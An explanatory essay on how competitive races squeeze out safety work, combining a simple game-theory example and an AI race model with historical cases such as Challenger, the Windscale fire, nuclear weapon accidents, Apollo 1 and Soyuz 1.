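# What nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous technologies teach about safety in a competitive race

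## How a race can squeeze out safety work

In a technology race, much of the reward, whether sales, prestige, or military or political advantage, depends on finishing before a rival. Governments raced to build the first atomic bomb and to put the first person on the Moon, and companies have raced to bring out airliners, reactors and vaccines. Many races do no harm and bring useful things sooner. But developers of a dangerous technology also have to find out whether it is safe, and a rival may use that time to get ahead.

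Shared hazard is harm from one racer's accident that falls on rivals and the public as well as on that racer. Production pressure is pressure from schedules, budgets or rivals that makes safety work look like delay. A race usually creates production pressure, but a tight budget can create it even without a rival.

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face this question today. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, while many of the possible harms fall on people outside the company. Governments face a similar choice when they believe that other countries are not adopting comparable safety measures. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) treat competition as an amplifier that makes every other kind of AI risk more likely and more severe. AI's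 record of accidents is short compared with those of nuclear power, aviation and medicine, which span decades.

### Two makers and one prize

Suppose two makers compete for a prize worth 100. Each can test its product fully or rush it. A tested product has a 2% chance of failing, and a rushed one has a 10% chance. Each maker puts its product into use whether or not it wins. A failure does damage worth 500, of which the maker bears 100 and other people bear the rest. If both makers test or both rush, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins 75% of the time.

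A maker's expected payoff is its chance of winning times 100, minus its chance of failure times the damage it bears. If both test, each expects 50 − 2 = 48. If only one rushes, it expects 75 − 10 = 65 and the tester expects 25 − 2 = 23. If both rush, each expects 50 − 10 = 40.

Each maker does better by 17 if it rushes, whatever its rival does. If the rival tests, rushing brings 65 instead of 48. If the rival rushes, rushing brings 40 instead of 23. So both rush, and each ends up with 40 instead of the 48 it would have had if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither maker is reckless or wrong about the odds. Other people fare much worse than the makers, since the total expected damage from the two products rises from 20 to 100.

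The result changes if the maker has to bear all 500.

| Choices | Maker bears 100 | Maker bears all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 48 each | 40 each |
| One rushes, one tests | 65 for the rusher, 23 for the tester | 25 for the rusher, 15 for the tester |
| Both rush | 40 each | 0 each |

With full liability, testing is more profitable whatever the rival does. It earns 40 rather than 25 if the rival tests, and 15 rather than 0 if the rival rushes. Partial liability is enough if the maker bears more than 312.5 of the damage, because rushing adds 25 to the expected prize and eight percentage points to the chance of failure. A smaller prize would also remove the incentive to rush. If the maker bears only 100 of the damage, testing is more profitable once the prize falls below 32.

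A common safety floor, meaning a minimum of safety work required of every competitor, also solves the problem without changing liability. If both makers have to test, each gets 48 and neither loses ground to the other, so both should prefer the rule to the race. But each would still gain 17 by cheating, so the expected penalty has to exceed 17. If inspectors catch only half of the cheats, the fine has to exceed 34. A promise by one maker alone is a poor substitute because it leaves that maker with 23 and the rival still rushing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, likewise calculates that one AI company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

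When each maker's failures also harm its rival, both makers want a rule more, but neither becomes safer on its own. If 100 of the damage from each failure falls on the rival, two makers that test get 46 each and two that rush get only 30, so the race lowers each maker's payoff by 16 instead of 8. But neither maker can change how much damage it suffers from the other's failures, so rushing still adds 17 to its own payoff.

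### An early model of a race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early statement of this logic for AI. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by cutting safety.

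In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A small cut in a team's safety level *s* raises its chance of winning by 1/μ per unit cut, and the gain from winning is *s* times the enmity *e*. But the cut also adds risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. When μ and *e* are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk drops to zero.

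More racers therefore mean more danger when the teams know nothing about capabilities, and Armstrong and colleagues found the same when every team knows everything. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can raise or lower the danger. Only weak teams then take risks with safety, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. With *e* at 1 and μ at 10, their formula gives a disaster risk of 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five. At low values of μ, extra teams still raise the risk.

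They were surprised to find that risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. For the same two teams with μ at 10, the risk is zero in that case, 1.3% when each team knows only its own capability, and 9.7% when all capabilities are public, because the leader then cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close. This finding looks less secure than the one on enmity, because in a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, cited by Gan, hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace.

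The model also shows a limit to what liability can do. Every team loses everything in a disaster, so in a sense each already bears the full damage, yet they still take the risk. Liability worked in the two-maker example because losing the prize was a small loss compared with the damage. It would do less to deter a government that thinks a rival's victory is nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

Evidence on how people behave in such a race is limited. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants who chose each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players made as many unsafe moves under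 the 60% ceiling as under the 90% one, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 players, participants were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had made one in the previous round. Falling behind also seemed to matter, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Every player had a rival, so the experiment could not measure how much the race itself added to unsafe behaviour.

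### Pressure inside an organisation: the Challenger launch

The makers in the example know the odds and choose, but real organisations often do not know the odds and can slide into danger without anyone deciding to accept it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) takes four mechanisms from earlier research on accidents: the burden of proof shifts to those who urge delay, people read past success as proof of safety, warnings get stuck between departments and levels of management, and overseers lose their independence. The paper traces these mechanisms through several disasters, including the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The idea of the normalization of deviance comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger.

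Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven astronauts died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the two rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised NASA managers not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12°C), the coldest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was 26 degrees (−3°C). One NASA manager said he was appalled by the advice. Thiokol's managers conferred privately for half an hour, and one of them asked the head of engineering, Bob Lund, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Thiokol then withdrew its objection.

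In an ordinary review, the contractor had to show that its hardware was ready to fly. But that evening, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", Lund told the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster in 1986. His engineers could not prove it because nobody had flown in such cold.

Managers drew the wrong lesson from past flights. The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found a burned ring, and as further damage appeared, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount they considered acceptable. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Presidential Commission, compared this to Russian roulette, saying the managers lowered their standards because they "got away with it last time". The earlier successes were weak evidence of safety. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth,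 and a vehicle with a 4% chance of disaster on every flight would still complete 24 flights in a row about three times in eight. The managers also missed the effect of temperature because they looked for a pattern only among the flights with damaged rings. Across all the flights, damage had occurred on three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above and on all four at 63 degrees or below.

Some people had seen the danger, but their warnings did not fully reach senior officials. An 18-page briefing in early 1985 linked low temperature to leaking gas, but the version presented at the top-level review at headquarters was a single chart that left out temperature. Later that year NASA's booster office placed a formal constraint on launches because of ring damage, and its manager waived the constraint six times in a row. The senior officials who approved the Challenger launch did not know about the constraint,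 the waivers or the engineers' objections the night before.

NASA's safety staff might have warned the managers who approved the Challenger launch, but the Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer to the telephone conference the night before. At the centre in charge of the boosters, the head of quality and reliability reported to the director who oversaw the hardware's development. The chief engineer at headquarters, responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

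Vaughan (2004) argues in *Theorizing disaster* that people caused the accident by conforming to NASA's rules, whereas the Commission's account suggests that managers knowingly took a chance. She recalls sharing the Commission's view until the thirteenth month of her research, when she discovered that the supposed violations had followed the rules. A waiver, for instance, was a signed document that recorded an extra review. The engineers who opposed the launch had themselves judged the ring damage acceptable in earlier analyses. Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster.

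Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had argued hardest against the launch, objected to Vaughan's account. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He has a point about the evening before the launch, when he and a colleague saw the danger and managers overruled them. Her explanation seems strongest for the years before, when engineers and managers agreed.

The Challenger disaster is better evidence about production pressure than about races. Vaughan mentions competition for supremacy in space, but she traces the pressure mostly to Congress and the White House, which had cut NASA's budget and judged the agency by its efficiency. NASA's leaders sped up the launch schedule to secure funding. Even under this pressure, NASA sometimes accepted delays. It had already postponed Challenger's launch three times, and the same booster engineers had once brought about a two-month delay.

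After the accident, NASA created a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's chief. In 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its way back to Earth. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that safety staff had again often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis.

### What pulls the other way

Competitors are more likely to neglect safety when the prize is large, when a rival is close or hated, or when the damage would fall on other people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a survey of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, notes that competition does not always reduce safety, and that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems are among the things that can change the outcome.

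Liability is the most direct of these forces, as the two-maker example showed, but a court cannot collect more than a company owns. A maker with assets of 100 can pay only 100 of the 500 in damage, whatever the law requires. Compulsory insurance can cover the rest. An insurer who covers the full 500 and checks how the maker works would charge about 10 for a tested product and 50 for a rushed one, so the maker would face the same payoffs as under full liability. If the insurer does not check and charges everyone the same, the maker has no reason to test.

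Customers can do part of the insurer's job if they can tell which product is safer. In the example, when the maker bears 100, rushing is worthwhile only if it wins more than 58% of contests against a tester. Buyers could push the chance of winning below that by avoiding the rushed product. Business customers have a particular reason to check safety, because an unsafe product costs them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models the AI industry and finds that competition among such customers generally leads the supplier to invest more in safety.

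A maker that expects to compete again has a reason to protect its reputation, since a failure now may hurt its chances of winning later prizes. But customers are slow to learn which makers are careful. A rushed product with a 10% chance of failure will usually get through its first trial, and someone who sees only that trial can hardly tell it from a tested product. Where failures are rare and very large, the first one customers see may be a disaster.

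Judging how much each of these forces mattered requires looking at the history, and the same five questions apply to every race. What was the prize, and who stood to lose it? Did the racers cut tests, staff, or the independence of the people who checked their work? Who knew of the danger at the time? The answer determines whether the racers took a gamble or made a mistake, but it can be hard to establish, and Vaughan and the Commission disagreed even with 122,000 pages of documents. What was the response, and did it bind every competitor or only the one that had the accident? Did the response last after memory of the accident faded and the budget was tight again?

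## The nuclear arms race, the Windscale fire and weapon accidents

On 10 October 1957, workers at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, discovered a fire in one of the site's two reactors. The reactor made plutonium for atomic bombs, and its operators had recently begun using it to make material for a hydrogen bomb too. The UK Atomic Energy Authority ran the site, and its official historian, Lorna Arnold, later persuaded the government to release its papers on the accident together. Her book *Windscale 1957* is the standard history, and most later accounts draw on it.

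### A race against a deadline

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, but an American law of 1946 stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with its allies. Britain then built its own bomb. Its leaders saw the weapon as proof that the country was still a great power and hoped that success would persuade the Americans to cooperate again.

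By the mid-1950s that proof required a hydrogen bomb. Britain could not beat the United States and the Soviet Union to one, but they could agree to ban nuclear tests before Britain had tested its own. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, it seemed quite possible in December 1955 that Britain had very little time left to test a megaton weapon, one as powerful as a million tons of TNT. A country that missed the deadline might never convince others that it had a working hydrogen bomb. Britain's first attempts, in May and June 1957, fell short of a megaton. The bomb's designers wanted much more tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and wanted it quickly.

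### How the reactor lost its safety margins

Each Windscale reactor, or pile, was a huge block of graphite with horizontal channels running through it. The channels held uranium rods in finned aluminium cans, and fans cooled them by blowing air through the channels and up a 120-metre chimney. The engineers had chosen air partly for safety, because a water-cooled pile of the American type might run out of control if it lost its cooling water. But hot uranium burns in air, so air cooling created a risk of fire.

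Managers at Windscale gave up the first safety margin in 1950, before the pile was in full operation. The aluminium in the fuel cartridges was absorbing too many neutrons, the particles that keep a nuclear reaction going, so they decided to trim the cartridges' cooling fins. There was no time to send the cartridges back to the factory that had made them, so staff at Windscale cut the fins themselves (Lowry, 2017).

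Making tritium further reduced the pile's safety margin. Tritium forms when neutrons strike lithium. The Authority had no time to build a reactor for this purpose, so it loaded Pile No. 1 with cartridges of a lithium-magnesium alloy, which burns easily. Lithium also absorbs neutrons, so the operators added enriched uranium to keep the reaction going. To raise output, designers then packed more material into each cartridge and ran the pile hotter. The new loads created hot spots away from the thermometers, which stayed where the original design had put them. Some technical staff warned of the danger, but their superiors went ahead.

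Neutrons knock atoms in the graphite out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy that can escape in a sudden burst of heat. This Wigner energy is named after the physicist Eugene Wigner, who warned the British about it on a visit. The designers had not allowed for it. After an unexplained rise in temperature in one of the piles, the operators began heating the graphite from time to time so that the atoms would slip back and release their energy gradually. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the heating of October 1957 was the eighth at Windscale. The person in charge had a memo of fewer than a hundred words as written guidance.

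The operators started heating the pile on 7 October by running it at low power. The next day they thought the release was dying away and heated the pile again, but parts of the core were still warming up. An official inquiry under Sir William Penney, who directed Britain's bomb programme, concluded that the second heating came too soon and too fast. It probably burst a uranium cartridge, and the exposed metal caught fire. Penney could not rule out that a lithium-magnesium cartridge had failed first, in which case the tritium work would have started the fire. Arnold thought the precise cause was still unclear.

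By the time anyone looked inside, on 10 October, about 120 channels were burning. Workers tried pushing the cartridges out with steel rods, then used carbon dioxide, without much effect. On the morning of 11 October the deputy general manager, Tom Tuohy, had firemen pump in water, although the water might have caused an explosion. The fire died after he also switched off the fans.

In *Windscale 1957, Lorna Arnold*, a reader's review of Arnold's book, RogerBW (2015) finds no villains in her history and notes that, despite technical objections, hardly anyone understood the risks in detail. That seems right for the heating procedure, which a pile making no tritium would have needed too. The flammable cartridges and the smaller fins look more like a gamble than a mistake, since people had pointed out the danger of the new loads. The hurry probably did most harm by ruling out slower choices,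 such as building a separate reactor for tritium or shutting the pile down to fit better instruments.

### The filters and the cancers

Ten years before the fire, Terence Price, a young physicist, had calculated what would happen if the pile burned and the air carried radioactive dust up the chimney. Leonard Owen, who chaired the design committee, replied, "Don't be so silly lad," on the grounds that nobody could filter two tons of air a second. Price took his worry to Sir John Cockcroft, the head of the Harwell research laboratory, who insisted on filters. By then construction of the chimneys was so far along that builders had to put the filters at the top. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025), engineers mocked them as "Cockcroft's follies".

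By a common estimate, the chimney filters caught about 95% of the radioactive dust. They caught less of the iodine, much of which escaped as vapour. Radioactive iodine settles on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, where it can cause cancer, especially in people exposed as children. The authorities banned milk from the worst-affected area for about six weeks and poured away some three million litres. The ban roughly halved the total thyroid dose in the surrounding county.

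The fire released about 1,800 terabecquerels of iodine-131 (a terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second). The pile's instruments had recorded little useful data, so Garland and Wakeford estimated the release from environmental measurements in *Atmospheric emissions from the Windscale accident of October 1957* (2007). Their results suggested that the release might have been twice as large as earlier estimates, and raised the expected toll from about 200 to about 240. A news report reposted by La Gazette Nucléaire gives these figures as cancer cases, whereas The Irish Times' *The unacceptable toll of Britain's nuclear disaster* gives them as deaths. They are more likely to be cases, because an estimate of 190 total cases included only about 100 deaths.

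Such totals come from multiplying very small doses by very large populations, and nobody has been able to confirm them by counting patients. An older calculation predicted about 60 thyroid cancers across Europe, eight of them near Windscale. In *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*, McNally, Wakeford and colleagues (2024) traced people born in the county between 1950 and 1958. Among 4,709 born in the two more contaminated areas, they found five thyroid cancers between 1981 and 2020, a rate about a third lower than in the rest of the county. With so few cases, the true rate could have been anywhere from a quarter to one and a half times the rate elsewhere. So the fire may have caused some cancers among these children, but a large increase is unlikely.

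### A secret report and a licensing law

The Penney inquiry was quick and not very independent. Hansard (1957), the record of debates in Parliament, lists its members as Penney, the deputy director of Harwell and two engineers from the Authority's panel of consultants. Penney's programme was the customer for Windscale's plutonium. Still, the inquiry interviewed 37 people in ten days and strongly criticised the Authority's organisation.

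The Authority wanted to publish the report in full. The Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, admired its "scrupulous honesty, even ruthlessness" but kept it secret. He feared the report would damage public confidence, and he had just negotiated a nuclear pact with the United States. He published a milder account, whose introduction blamed the fire partly on poor instruments and partly on misjudgements by the operating staff. Arnold thought this unjust to people who had fought the fire bravely after an accident that "had become inevitable". The full report stayed secret for thirty years.

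Neither Windscale pile ran again after the fire, but Britain still achieved its goal. It tested a 1.8-megaton hydrogen bomb in November 1957, four weeks after the fire, and signed a lasting agreement on nuclear cooperation with the United States the following July.

The main legal response was the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act of 1959. Anyone it covered needed a licence to build or run a reactor. The minister could revoke a licence, and a new inspectorate advised on its conditions. *A Significant Moment in the Development of Nuclear Liability and Compensation* (Batten, 2011) shows that before the fire, ministers had been vague about who would pay for an accident, and that the Authority did not insure its plants. Under the Act, a licensed operator had to compensate victims even if it was not at fault, and had to hold insurance for up to £5 million per accident. Introducing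 the bill, the Minister of Power, Lord Mills, called the sum more than adequate, since claims from Windscale had come to less than £100,000. Lord Wilmot, for the opposition, objected that nobody could know how much damage a future accident might do.

But the Act exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, and therefore Windscale. According to Hansard (1958), Lord Mills argued that the Authority's work was mainly experimental, that inspections would cause delays, and that inspectors would need to be as expert as the Authority's own scientists. The Authority did have unlimited liability, and it strengthened its own safety branch on the advice of a separate committee. It also had to follow the inspectors' codes of practice "so far as practicable". However, the binding rules covered only civil power stations and not the military programme, where the accident had happened.

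Parliament closed the gap slowly. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, fuel processing came under the law in 1970, the rest of the Authority in the 1990s, and the weapons factories only in 1997. The inspectorate used the power it had. In the early 1970s it stopped work on the reactors at Hartlepool because one inspector was unhappy with the boilers, and the redesign took nearly 18 months. Ronald Gausden, who had managed the Windscale piles at the time of the fire, became chief inspector in 1976.

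### Hydrogen bombs in plane crashes

The United States had to keep finished weapons safe while flying some of them around the world. From the late 1950s, its air force practised and then maintained an airborne alert, keeping some bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground.

On 24 January 1961 one of these bombers broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out. One came down by parachute and went through most of the steps needed to arm it as it fell. A safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' electrical systems, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. In January 1966 another bomber collided with its refuelling plane above Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off, scattering plutonium over farmland,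 and the navy needed about 80 days to recover a bomb from the sea. Two years later, a cabin fire brought down a bomber near Thule, an American base in Greenland. The explosives in all four bombs detonated, again without a nuclear explosion, and contaminated the sea ice.

The US Air Force reduced routine flights with nuclear weapons after the Palomares crash and ended them after the Thule crash. By 1968 the United States could rely on missiles in silos and submarines to survive a first strike, so the flights no longer gave much military advantage. That is partly why safety concerns prevailed.

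Also in 1968, the Pentagon required that new weapons have no more than a one in a million chance of accidental nuclear detonation in a crash or fire, and one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. To meet this standard, engineers at Sandia put the parts that set off the bomb behind an electrical barrier. One kind of switch lets power through only after receiving a complex signal that stray current is very unlikely to produce. Other components are designed to fail early in a fire, disabling the bomb before the heat can damage the switches.

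Weapons with this system entered service in 1977, but older bombs without it remained in use. Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer, spent years pressing for their repair or retirement, but the armed services preferred to spend the money on new weapons. In 1990 an expert panel was still urging Congress to deal with the problem. A race can therefore delay safety work even after engineers know how to do it.

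Coded locks guard against unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In 1960 members of Congress visiting Europe were alarmed by how lightly American soldiers guarded bombs on allied aircraft, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe. Some officers resisted, fearing that a lost code would disable a weapon in wartime, and the navy kept the locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War. But a country could want its enemy to have them too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar.

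### Good design or good luck?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the American record to test two theories of accidents. One is that organisations can run hazardous technology very reliably if their leaders put safety first, train people well, provide backups and learn from errors. The other, the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", is that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and that leave little time to intervene. Perrow also argued that backups can make matters worse by adding complexity.

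Sagan expected the first theory to do well, because few organisations had more money, discipline or reason to be careful than the American nuclear forces. Instead he found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing the fence, which he had mistaken for an intruder. The alarm set off a faulty signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, where pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

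Thule was Sagan's most troubling example. The bomber had been circling there to watch an early-warning radar, so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a broken communications line. But if the plane had crashed onto the base and one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the plane, just as in an attack, so the backup had created a new way to start a war by mistake. Sagan also found that officers had reasons to hide errors or explain them away, which made it hard for the organisation to learn.

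However, no accident has ever caused a nuclear weapon to produce a nuclear explosion. At Goldsboro the switch prevented one, and at Palomares and Thule the bombs' conventional explosives went off without causing one. Todd La Porte, one of the researchers behind the more hopeful theory, also objected that his group had studied how some organisations managed to have so few accidents, and had never promised that there would be none.

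The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion is reassuring, but less so than it sounds. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a 5% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a one in five chance of no explosion in all 32. Some of the weapons also lacked their nuclear core and could not have exploded, so fewer than 32 accidents really tested the risk. The record therefore cannot distinguish a risk of one in a million per accident from one of a few in a hundred. The case for the safety of later weapons rests mainly on their design and on tests of their components, and Sagan's evidence is a good reason not to rely on the record alone.

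### Races against rivals who were not there

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader cuts safety when it knows the runner-up is near. A leader that mistakenly believes this would do the same, and two of the most important such beliefs of the nuclear age were wrong.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began largely out of fear that Germany would build one first. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war and gave up control of the research, which continued on a small scale. American investigators found evidence of this in captured papers in late 1944. The project continued anyway, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left it because Germany had no bomb.

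The second mistake was the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets might have 500 long-range missiles by about 1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Photographs from the first spy satellites then showed that the United States was ahead, and in September 1961 intelligence analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably four. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Fear of a Soviet missile attack, a danger that hardly existed yet, had also been a leading argument for airborne alert, and was partly why the bombs that fell on Goldsboro were in the air.

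In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), an essay for people worried about AI, the catastrophic-risk researcher Haydn Belfield draws a warning from both episodes. He discusses the physicist Leo Szilard, who helped persuade President Roosevelt to start atomic research, and Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who worked on American nuclear war plans. Both men were clever and well informed, thought they had to help their own side win, and later regretted what they had helped to build. Belfield advises questioning claims of a race before acting on them, especially when few people can see the evidence.

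The fears of a German bomb and a missile gap were wrong, but two cases do not show that such fears are usually wrong. The Soviet Union did race to build a hydrogen bomb, and Britain's deadline was real because the three nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958. Szilard could not have known in 1939 what Germany would decide in 1942. The stronger criticism is that neither the bomb project nor the missile programme slowed down much when better information arrived. The missile gap also shows the value of checking. Air force analysts, whose service would receive the new missiles, gave some of the highest estimates, and experts debated the question for years before satellite photographs settled it.

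### What the rivals agreed on

The Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments. Messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had sometimes taken many hours to arrive, and in June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. It reduced the danger of misunderstanding for both without requiring either to give up weapons.

Stopping nuclear tests was harder. The moratorium that began in 1958, an agreed stop to a kind of work until rules for it exist, had no means of enforcement. The Soviet Union broke it in September 1961, and the United States resumed testing two weeks later. Negotiations for a complete ban then stalled over inspections. Instruments at the time could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and the two countries could not agree on how many inspections each should allow on its territory.

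The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect cheating from outside, but allowed them underground. Atmospheric tests also spread radioactive fallout over everyone, including the country that carried them out, so the treaty removed most of a shared hazard without requiring its members to give up the arms race. Underground testing continued for decades and countries kept developing new weapons, but the world's average radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 and has since fallen by more than 90%. France and China, which were still building their arsenals, refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

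## The Moon race, Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

The United States and the Soviet Union were also racing in space, mainly for prestige. The Soviet Union followed its first satellite with the first person in space, Yuri Gagarin, in April 1961. Six weeks later, President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the end of the decade.

*Moon in the Crosshairs* (Day and Siddiqi, 2003), a history of what American intelligence knew about the Soviet Moon programme, describes Kennedy as responding to an impression of American weakness. The Soviet Union had no such programme in 1961. Its leaders probably took Kennedy's speech for a bluff. They ordered a landing of their own only in August 1964, and wanted it in 1967 or 1968, in time for the fiftieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. So for three years NASA, like the builders of the Minuteman missiles,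 was racing a rival that had hardly started.

### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee climbed into an Apollo capsule on top of an unfuelled rocket in Florida to practise a countdown. Technicians sealed the cabin and filled it with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, two pounds above normal air pressure. In orbit the oxygen would have been at about five pounds, and materials would have burned less fiercely.

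At 6.31 in the evening the crew reported a fire. The cabin burst about 15 seconds later. The innermost of its three hatches opened inwards, and the pressure of the hot gas held it shut, so the crew could not get out. Five workers took turns at the hatches in smoke so thick that they had to work by touch. The astronauts died from breathing toxic gas.

NASA's review board never determined for certain what started the fire, but thought it was probably an electrical arc near the floor. In NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, the board called the test conditions "extremely hazardous" because the cabin also contained a lot of flammable material. Yet nobody had classed the test as hazardous. There was no procedure for a fire inside the cabin, and no fire or medical team stood by. NASA's *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board* explains that the agency routinely reserved the "hazardous"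 label for tests involving dangers such as fuel, live explosives or high-pressure tanks. The astronauts had even asked to practise an emergency exit at the end of this test because a later test, with a fuelled rocket, would be dangerous.

Experience had made the test seem safe. According to Smithsonian Magazine, NASA had run the same test without incident before every crewed flight of its two earlier spacecraft, Mercury and Gemini. The Apollo capsule had also already spent more than six hours filled with pure oxygen above normal air pressure. These oxygen tests had left no damage to warn managers, unlike the burned O-rings that managers had seen before the Challenger launch 19 years later. Time quoted Frank Borman, an astronaut on the board, in 1967 as saying, "We overlooked the possibility of a spacecraft fire." This suggests that the fire resulted more from an oversight than from a risk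 NASA knowingly took.

But there were many signs of hurry. When the capsule reached NASA, its maker, North American Aviation, had not carried out 113 significant engineering orders, and engineers issued another 623 after delivery. NASA and the company agreed orally to run the test without completing the required checklist. A 209-page revision of the test procedure came out the evening before the test. The board concluded that the revision had not contributed to the fire, but that staff had too little time to learn it.

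NASA had known for more than a year that the contractor was in trouble. In late 1965 Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, reviewed the company because of what NASA called its "continual failure" to make the necessary progress, and he sent his findings to its president that December. NASA's chief, James Webb, was apparently unaware of the report until after the fire. The report had little direct bearing on the disaster, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, which displays a Senate memo about it, though people have often treated it as an ignored warning. Phillips was responding to delays, so his review probably added to the production pressure as well as exposing poor work.

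Webb persuaded President Johnson to let NASA investigate itself, and six of the review board's eight members worked for the agency. Many reporters expected a cover-up, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*. But the board's report of some 3,300 pages strongly criticized both NASA and the contractor. The inquiry was no more independent than Penney's at Windscale, but NASA published the results within three months of the fire.

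### The flight of Soyuz 1

In March 1967 General Nikolai Kamanin, who ran cosmonaut training, told Warsaw Radio that unnecessary haste had killed the Apollo crew and that the Soviet Union was in no such hurry. But no cosmonaut had flown for two years, during which NASA had flown ten Gemini missions, and Soviet leaders wanted a success before May Day. They planned to launch two of the new Soyuz spacecraft a day apart, dock them in orbit and have two men cross from one to the other.

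Soyuz had been tested three times without a crew, and the historian Asif Siddiqi, in The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, calls the results catastrophic. The first craft could not point itself properly for its return and was lost. The second was still on the ground when its rocket exploded and wrecked the launch pad. The third came down in February 1967 with a hole in its heat shield and sank in a lake. RussianSpaceWeb's *Kosmos-140* describes the third flight as a great success until the very end, but its landing failures would have endangered a crew.

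The obvious next step was another uncrewed flight, but Vasilii Mishin, who headed the design bureau, asked the people responsible for each system whether it was ready for a crew, and most said yes. Siddiqi names three senior men who objected at various stages, one because engineers had not tested the strengthened heat shield enough. The majority outvoted them each time. On 14 April technical staff reported at least 101 faults in the two spacecraft. Kamanin wrote in his diary the next day that he did not feel confident but had no strong grounds for objecting to the launch.

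Vladimir Komarov took off alone in Soyuz 1 on 23 April. One of his two solar panels failed to open, and two of the systems for pointing the craft malfunctioned. Controllers cancelled the second launch and told him to come home. After two failed attempts, he lined up the capsule largely by hand, a procedure he had never practised, and fired the engine correctly. Then the main parachute stuck in its container. The reserve parachute tangled with the small parachute meant to pull out the main one, and the capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour.

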